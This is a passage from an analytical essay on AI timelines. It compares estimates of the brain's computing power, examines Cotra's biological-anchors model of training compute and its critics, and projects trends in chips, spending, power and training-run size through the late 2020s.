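Carlsmith gives most weight to counting synapses and spikes, but he also compared the result with an estimate based on AI systems that recognise pictures. EfficientNet-B2, which is about as accurate as a person on a standard test, uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If true human quality needs 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, then the task uses between one ten-thousandth and one-thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would then perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

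He admits that he made up the 100 and the 1%. Other choices he considers give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, so the calculation suggests only that his main range is not much too low.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, with the right software. This is not an estimate of the minimum needed. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but not whether a better design would need fewer.

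| Method | Source | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by size | Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ |
| Retina, scaled by number of neurons | Merkle, 1989 | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses and firing rates | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Synapses and firing rates | Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses and lower firing rates | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Energy of nerve impulses | Merkle, 1989 | At most 2 × 10¹⁵ |
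| Heat from erasing information | Carlsmith, 2020 | At most about 10²¹ |
| Emulation of groups of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁵ |
| Emulation of individual spikes | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ |
| Emulation of electrical behaviour within cells | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²² |
| Emulation of chemistry within cells | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²⁵ |
| Emulation of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10⁴³ |
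| Communication between neurons | AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Picture recognition, scaled up | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Central figure from all methods | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Most of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's functions, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to reproduce its biology, which has no natural level at which to stop adding detail.

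Carlsmith uses a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, to show how much counting parts can overstate computing power. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at a billion cycles a second. An investigator who didn't know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Estimates of the brain's computing power based on counting synapses may be too high for the same reason.

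A model can also be too simple. It may omit a detail that matters, and neuroscientists can't yet tell which details do. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. This is a reason to keep some probability on high estimates, though not to make them the best guess.

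The functional figures are the relevant ones for forecasting human-level AI, because the usual definitions concern what a machine can do. The higher figures are appropriate for Chalmers's emulation argument, at least until someone learns which details an emulation can omit. Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, running a brain would cost $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate, but $1 trillion an hour if the chemistry inside cells had to be included.

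Some of the agreement among the functional estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Kurzweil, Bostrom, Carlsmith and AI Impacts all started from the number of synapses and how often neurons fire. An error in that approach would affect all four. The retina and picture-recognition estimates are more independent, but both depend on a guess about how a small part of the brain compares with the rest.

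A sensible working range for the brain's computing power is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, centred on 10¹⁵, with a small probability of something much higher. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, hardware at the top of this range will reach a given price about 27 years after hardware at the bottom.

### Comparison with an AI chip

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000, so the ten chips needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100,000. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a precision that Carlsmith guesses is adequate for synapses. Jensen Huang put the price of chips of that generation at $30,000 to $40,000.

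One B200 therefore has more than four times Carlsmith's central figure. Reaching the top of his range, 10¹⁷, would take 23 chips, costing $700,000 to $900,000. Tracking individual spikes, at 10¹⁸, would take 223 chips, costing $7 million to $9 million. Modelling the electrical behaviour of cells, at 10²², would take 2.2 million chips, costing $67 billion to $89 billion. The largest technology companies could afford that, but it is far more than anyone would pay for one artificial worker. These prices exclude electricity, buildings and the equipment that connects the chips.

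A brain-like machine would need memory as well as speed, and on current chips memory may be harder to supply. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. A single B200 chip could do the arithmetic, but it has only about 0.19 terabytes of memory, so storing one brain at that rate would take more than 500 chips and cost $16 million to $21 million.

Bostrom argued that memory would not be the bottleneck, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for every operation per second. AI chips now have far less memory than that ratio implies. The B200 performs more than 20,000 operations a second for each byte it holds. A lack of memory has already affected brain simulations. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses of his simulated brain, which he didn't have, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step.

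Moving the data is a separate problem. Suppose 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, and the chip must fetch one byte for each. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so even if that memory could hold a simulation of the whole brain, the chip would need more than 12 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Dividing the work among 500 chips solves that, but many spikes must then travel between chips, which is slower than reading from a chip's own memory.

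A machine that copied only the brain's functions might need far fewer computing resources. Bostrom expected that replacing groups of a thousand neurons with efficient programs would reduce the memory needed at least tenfold. But knowing the brain's computing power in FLOP/s is not enough to write those programs. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That was above Carlsmith's whole range, but it did not produce human-level AI. Grace had pointed out five years earlier that if computers passed the brain's computing power uneventfully, this would be evidence against the view that hardware is all that matters.

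What was missing was a program. AI developers now get one by training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier whose training took about a billion times as many operations as labeling one picture.

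## Estimating the computing power needed for training

Developers train a neural network by giving it examples to predict or tasks to attempt and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training GPT-3 took as many operations as running it non-stop for about 2,700 years at ten word-fragments a second. A forecaster who considers only the computing power needed to run a program assumes that the program already exists.

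*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate training compute from biology. It estimates how many operations it would take to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI, because a system that automated scientific research might be transformative without being able to do most jobs.

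Cotra used six biological quantities, called *anchors*, to estimate the computing power needed for training. She gave each anchor a weight equal to her probability that its estimate is roughly correct.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's operations from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
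| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
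| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

These figures come from the report itself. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives slightly different medians and swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

### The lifetime anchor

A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

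GPT-3 used about a third of this in 2020. Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year, used about 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty lifetimes. PaLM therefore passed the benchmark but was not human-level AI.

With the methods of 2022, 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough to train human-level AI. A human lifetime's worth of computation may still be enough, because the brain's speed is so uncertain. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the working range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, five times what GPT-4 used. A different method might also succeed with 10²⁴ FLOP. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, every adult has learned with that much computation, although children start with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

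GPT-3's training was also more like giving a very small brain an enormous amount of experience than giving a human brain a normal childhood. It was trained on 300 billion word fragments, which would take a person about 10¹¹ seconds to read, or a hundred lifetimes. Dividing its training compute by that time gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second of reading, about one three-hundredth of what the human brain uses.

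Cotra expected the raw figure to be too low and moved the median up a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. She noted that AI systems already needed far more experience than people do, and that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language. She also cited a comparison that found human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

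A second adjustment raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a somewhat larger run could have produced transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ and discounted values up to 10²⁷. The absence of such runs in 2020 was weaker evidence than she thought, because her argument assumes that companies knew which runs would be profitable. Hardly anyone had tried larger runs, and within three years OpenAI had found it worthwhile to train GPT-4 with 200 times as much computation as AlphaStar.

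### The neural-network anchors

Cotra's other estimates mostly start from the size of the system and work out how much experience it needs. Her formula is

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text). P is the number of parameters. The model must learn from K × P^α pieces of experience, so larger models need more of them. H, which Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*, is the length of each piece in subjective seconds. It is roughly how much experience a developer needs to see to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

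She applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would need to be smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and that learning a game takes an hour. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ practice games. Training therefore takes 10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020.

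For a transformative model, Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than nature's. Judging by the neural networks of 2020, such a model would have about one parameter for every 30 of these operations, so P is 3 × 10¹⁴, a little below the number of synapses in a brain. With these central values and a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10³² FLOP. This is only a rough guide, because Cotra used a range for each quantity and reported a median of about 10³¹.

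The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, and she thought that this kind of training could automate much of customer service and routine programming. But she expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. OpenAI's Dota program had practised for 7,000 subjective years, while professional players train for a few. Animals evolved their ability to learn through selection over lives that lasted months or years. If developers have to select models in the same way, they may need to run a model for a subjective year to see whether it has become a better learner.

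She also listed ways to avoid such long horizons. People can reward a step they expect to turn out well, as adults praise children for doing homework. A model can imitate experts, or make a long decision through many short steps of reasoning. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones.

Her uncertainty about the horizon matters more than her uncertainty about most of the biology. A horizon a million times as long needs a million times the training compute, because the formula multiplies everything else by the horizon. The working range for the brain's speed spans a factor of about 10,000, but the effect of that uncertainty on training compute is nearly squared, since a larger model also needs more data.

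*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor. According to METR's measurements, AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is moving on to tasks that take hours. But METR's *time horizon* is how long a task a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed to train it. A model trained mainly to predict the next word may be able to do a day's work. If so, its success would support the short-horizon anchor. The evidence is mixed because companies now also train models on whole tasks, with feedback only at the end.

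### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far less than it would take to record the strength of every synapse in a brain. Evolution selected among these compact instructions for growing a brain, without adjusting each synapse separately. The genome anchor assumes that AI researchers could do something similar. It keeps F at 10¹⁶ but sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the genome, and uses horizons of 1 to 32 years. The much smaller number of parameters largely offsets the long horizon, and the median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

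Nobody knows how to build the kind of system the genome anchor assumes. It would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, while ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. Cotra also tested the idea on the video-game example. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so the same model would need only 7.5 × 10⁸ hours of practice and cost less than $3 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn this way, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor. She gave it a weight of 10%, mainly because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

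### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor assumes that training will be about as inefficient as natural selection. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in animals at any moment:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The last two numbers describe nematodes, a group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. The world's nematodes perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform almost as much, 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but there have been billions of people for only about two centuries, while Cotra assumed that tiny animals had been this abundant throughout the period. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had performed 10²⁴ operations, they would have contributed 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of the total.

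Some critics find it absurd to count the worms, since nearly all of them had nothing to do with how humans evolved. Counting them is harmless if the figure serves only as an upper limit, because it just makes the limit looser. But Cotra also placed 10% of her probability around the figure, so the objection matters more here.

She gave good reasons to expect a lower figure. Natural populations grow as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than an efficient search would need, and an animal's survival depends heavily on luck. Machine learning already looks much more efficient. If evolution is assumed to run at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, AlphaStar's entire training took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, and GPT-4's took as much as two seconds. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary methods are so inefficient.

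### Whether the animals need a world

Sempere (2022) pointed out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that rerunning evolution would require simulating the environment as well as the neurons that respond to it, just as a program that learns Go by playing must keep track of the board. He didn't know how detailed the environment would have to be. It might need no more detail than Minecraft, which runs on a computer with about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or it might have to be a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere.

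The extra computation depends on how the detail is distributed. Running one Minecraft computer for the whole of evolution would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible compared with Cotra's 10⁴¹. If the surroundings get as much computation as the nervous systems, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the total only doubles, and there is enough for about four Minecraft computers on every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface. But giving each of the 10²¹ worms its own Minecraft computer would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, tens of millions of times Cotra's figure.

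Cotra expected simulating the environment to take much less computing power than running the model. That assumption is safe for a model that learns from text, but much less safe for a rerun of evolution, where the environment includes all the other animals.

### Recalculating evolution

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected other estimates during a mentorship project in 2023. The highest, from the blogger Meandering Moose, is for simulating life atom by atom. It multiplies 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, by a million for other life and the environment, and by 10¹⁶ seconds. At one operation per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The factor of a million is a guess, and one operation per second is probably far too few to simulate an atom.

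Ege Erdil, a co-author of the determinist essay, started from energy. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, which by Landauer's principle could pay for erasing at most 10⁴⁷ bits a year at the temperature of outer space. Erdil then made these reductions:

- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP involves erasing many bits
- a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems work far above the theoretical minimum energy
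- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- a factor of 100, because the Earth is about 100 times as warm as outer space

That leaves roughly 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Erdil also considered whether human intelligence was a lucky accident, and thought that allowing for this would add at most six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure.

Ahuja and Schmidt kept the energy approach but replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of living things. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the rate for the whole body. Both are close to Cotra's 10⁴¹, but all three figures depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Ahuja and Schmidt call their results upper limits, but they are upper limits at most on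 the computation that animals performed. They acknowledge that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did.

Astral Codex Ten says Cotra's report puts the number of calculations in all animal brains at 10⁴⁵, but the report's figure is 10⁴¹. Erdil's estimate of a different quantity happens to be 10⁴⁵, so it helps to check which figure a citation of the evolution anchor uses. If computing power doubles every two years, growing from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁵ would take about 27 years.

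### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejects the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he uses an imaginary conversation with Moravec and other forecasters to argue that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. The first follows a fairly steady trend. The second is hard to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third, because studying the brain can show only how much computing power its own design needs.

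Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do billions of things at once. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel calculations one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. The brain also uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation, and he saw no reason to think evolution had made the brain's software any closer to perfect.

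Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are meant to bound the answer, not pinpoint it. Cotra estimated the cost of one brute-force route. By the time that route is affordable, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one, so a more efficient design would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that even the most demanding anchors may become affordable this century.

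This reply works only if the brute-force route leads to transformative AI at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably didn't. He suspected that a system built like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Cotra was 80% sure that the computing power estimated by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and 90% sure if she included the evolution anchor. Events since then favour her, because GPT-3's successors have improved far beyond GPT-4, though new training methods have contributed as well as scale.

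Yudkowsky's objection is still strong against any use of the anchors as a lower limit, because nothing in biology shows that human-level AI must take 10³¹ FLOP, or even 10²⁴. An upper limit also can't justify a central estimate, just as being 90% sure that a journey takes less than ten hours doesn't show that it will probably take five.

### Whether averaging the anchors helps

Astral Codex Ten defends the mixture of anchors by arguing that the extremes cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. The table confirms this, since Cotra put 35% of her probability on anchors below the medium-horizon one and 35% above it, counting "none of these", so the median stays near 3 × 10³⁴ with or without those other anchors.

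But the cancellation comes from the weights she chose. Averaging reduces error when several people independently measure the same thing, because some measure too high and others too low. The anchors are competing guesses that differ by a factor of 10¹³. Combining them is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about which is right, but it doesn't make the middle one more accurate.

Critics of the review went further and argued that a method which produces an anchor consisting almost entirely of worms gives reason to distrust its other anchors too. They also pointed out that multiplying five numbers, each wrong by about a factor of two, typically gives a result wrong by a factor of less than five, because the errors partly cancel. Nobody knows the horizon length to within a factor of a thousand, so estimates that depend on it don't deserve the same trust.

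The first criticism is too sweeping, because the neural-network anchors don't use the worms. The second is right. Suppose someone thinks that the success of language models favours short horizons, and gives 10% to the lifetime anchor, 45% to the short horizon, 5% to the genome, 25% to the medium horizon, 8% to the long horizon, 3% to evolution and 4% to none of these. If we treat each anchor as a single point at its median, changing the weights alone lowers the overall median from 3 × 10³⁴ to 10³¹ FLOP. That is a factor of 3,000, or about 23 years if computing power doubles every two years.

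## Projecting how much computing power will be available

The examples so far have assumed that computing power doubles every two years. The compute used in training runs has grown much faster, because companies have spent more on each run as well as buying better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. At that rate, a 3,000-fold increase takes five years instead of 23. A hardware-based timeline therefore depends heavily on how long the fast growth lasts.

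### The factors behind the growth

The training compute of a run is

C = p × S × L × u

where *p* is the peak speed that a dollar of chips provides, *S* is the value of the chips, *L* is how long the run lasts, and *u* is the *utilisation*, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For example, $1 billion buys about 38,000 H100s at their 2025 price of $26,000, with a combined peak speed of 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running them for 100 days at 30% utilisation gives 10²⁶ FLOP.

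| Factor | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per dollar of chips | 1.49× | 1.36× to 1.66× |
| Value of the chips used | about 2.5× | – |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.5× |
| Product of these three | 5.2× | – |
| Training compute, measured directly | 5× | 4× to 6× |

The 2.5 comes from dividing Epoch AI's figure for annual growth in the cost of a training run, 3.5-fold, by its figure for growth in run length, 1.4-fold. Researchers usually charge a run only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses, as *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) does, so a run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much. If Epoch calculated the 3.5 this way, dividing it by 1.4 leaves 2.5 for the chips. Genewein and colleagues also put the growth in hardware investment at about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49, 3.5 and 1.4 together mistakenly counts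 run length twice and gives 7.3.

The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the figures cover different years. An earlier breakdown by Epoch AI, using 63 models released since 2018, produced a looser match. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and run length 1.53-fold, which multiply to 3.6-fold, while training compute measured directly grew 4.2-fold. The results differ because many models lacked data on at least one factor. Utilisation rose by roughly 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models.

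Small errors in a yearly growth rate compound quickly. Over five years, growth of 4× a year multiplies training compute by about 1,000, and growth of 6× multiplies it by about 7,800.

### How the rates are measured

Epoch AI estimates that the peak speed of AI chips per dollar spent rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total peak speed of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars, and then fitted a curve to the twelve results. It multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers being processed, so running twice as fast at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement.

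The rise was very uneven. Speed per dollar grew at 6% a year until mid-2024, then at roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200. Anyone measuring the trend in mid-2024 would have thought chips had almost stopped improving. The longer-term rate is also 49% a year, since Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016.

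These figures use the speeds on specification sheets and leave out servers and networking. They are also a poor guide to what a developer who rents chips will pay in a given year. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Spending is harder to measure because companies seldom publish what a run cost. Researchers estimate it from hardware, energy, cloud rental prices and staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that it had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (range 2.0 to 3.1). The latest figure is 3.5×, which implies that spending has accelerated. Company accounts are more reliable but include the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all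 of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

The estimate for run length rests on 38 large language models released since 2020.

### The largest known training run

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its training run equals the computation of 500 human lifetimes if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Companies have disclosed little about their models since early 2025, so a larger run has probably gone unlisted. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release, the largest at the end of 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

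The hardware for a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 20% utilisation, it could repeat Grok 4's training in 19 days and complete the larger run in just over six months.

But companies don't always train the largest model they can. Each of OpenAI's GPT models used to take roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025, after GPT-4.5, a very large model, had disappointed many people. A forecast of available computing power may therefore be higher than what developers choose to use in a single training run.

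### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer who waits before starting a training run can use better chips and methods from the first day. Waiting is the better choice if the run would otherwise exceed a certain length.

Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, and the run has to finish by a fixed date. A run of length *L* starts *L* years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL), so what it achieves is proportional to

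L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, *g* is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI uses those two rates and gets the same 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. On current trends, developers will reach the limit around May 2027, though they could reach it as late as September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5.2× to about 3.7× a year, unless developers made up the difference by adding chips faster.

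### Why spending cannot keep growing at this rate

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If that cost then grew 3.5-fold a year, a single run would cost more than the world's annual output by about 2036. The growth has to slow before then, and the evidence on chips and money suggests it will slow much sooner.

So far, leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling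 their computing power, they would need the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if investment only doubled each year, it would exceed the world's annual economic output in 2034.

The companies paying for the chips are already investing nearly all they earn. The largest cloud companies expected to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI calculated in June that by the third quarter five of them would be investing more than their operations bring in, so any further increase has to come from savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

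AI developers need fast-growing revenue to pay for their share. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. By the third quarter, the company's spending on compute and infrastructure had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. If that spending keeps quadrupling every year, revenue must grow almost as fast or investors must cover the difference. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

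That seems right for the next year or two, but it cannot stay right for long. Quadrupling an annual revenue of $45 billion four times gives about $11.5 trillion, more than a third of the current US economy. Growth near the present rate could continue into the 2030s only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

### Power and manufacturing

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI. The company expects to reach at least ten gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* noted that by January 2026 the power capacity of all AI data centres was comparable to New York State's peak demand. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion and takes about two years to build, so models trained in 2028 will mostly use sites that are already planned or under construction.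 Projections for the next two years are therefore much more reliable than later ones.

The computing power of the AI chips produced is already growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. With run length growing 1.4-fold a year, fivefold growth in training compute requires 3.6 times as much computing speed each year, so the largest run has to use an ever larger share of the world's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months, which is also 2.5-fold a year. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is two and a half times the size of Colossus 2, but the trend would require more than four times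 the size of Colossus 2 by then. Developers can close the gap by spreading a run over several sites, but they then have to send data between them.

### The argument that chips have stopped improving

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let AI models run on cheaper chips, thinks hardware improvements are nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he points out that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but chips also have to move data from memory, and larger memories are slower because they are farther from the processor. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. Engineers could easily build a chip with an enormous peak speed, he argues, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough to use that speed.

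He thinks chip performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects the remaining gains, from better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers added a general rule that linear progress needs exponentially more resources. As long as chips improved exponentially, developers could get steady progress for a roughly steady increase in cost. Once chips stop improving, each step costs several times as much as the last. He expected scaling to last one or perhaps two more years, and concluded that AGI will not happen.

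Dan Fu, a computer scientist at Together AI, which sells computing services to AI developers, replied a week later. According to the company's summary in *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers use their present chips inefficiently. Training runs for leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reached only about 20% of peak speed, and chips used to answer users' questions often ran below 10%. He also argued that finished models lag behind hardware, because developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips and the results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were not yet known.

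### What can be checked

Dettmers is wrong about peak speed per dollar. The V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017, provided about 1.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations a second per dollar at the price Carlsmith used. The B200 provides about 10¹², or six times as much. Shorter number formats can't explain the difference, because bit-operations already account for precision.

The evidence supports him better on memory. A V100 can read 0.9 terabytes a second from memory and a B200 can read 8, but the B200 costs three to four times as much, so memory speed per dollar has risen only about two and a half times. Memory's share of AI chips' component costs also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

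Readers can also check Fu's 20% figure for utilisation whenever a developer publishes the details of a training run. Even if it is right, raising utilisation would add less compute than he implies. Reaching 100% would multiply training compute by five, which is one year of growth at the recent rate, and developers could do it only once. There is more room for improvement in running finished models. Epoch AI reported in November that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over the past year, while their arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Software and system design are therefore getting more out of each unit of peak speed, as Fu predicted.

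Other parts of the dispute are much harder to settle. Dettmers believes that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is close to the best that physics allows, but nobody can compare it with designs that don't exist yet. Whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024 while training compute multiplied, which fits his rule. But the length of task that the same models can complete has grown exponentially.

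The step from hardware to "AGI will not happen" is the weakest part of Dettmers's argument. If progress needs ever more resources, it will slow down, but it could still pass human level first. A single B200 already exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, so by that standard hardware would be sufficient even if chips stopped improving. Dettmers also requires AGI to do physical work, and thinks training data for robots costs too much to collect. That may delay robots, but it has nothing to do with the limits of chips. His deadline for scaling hasn't passed, although 2026 was not the disappointing year he feared.

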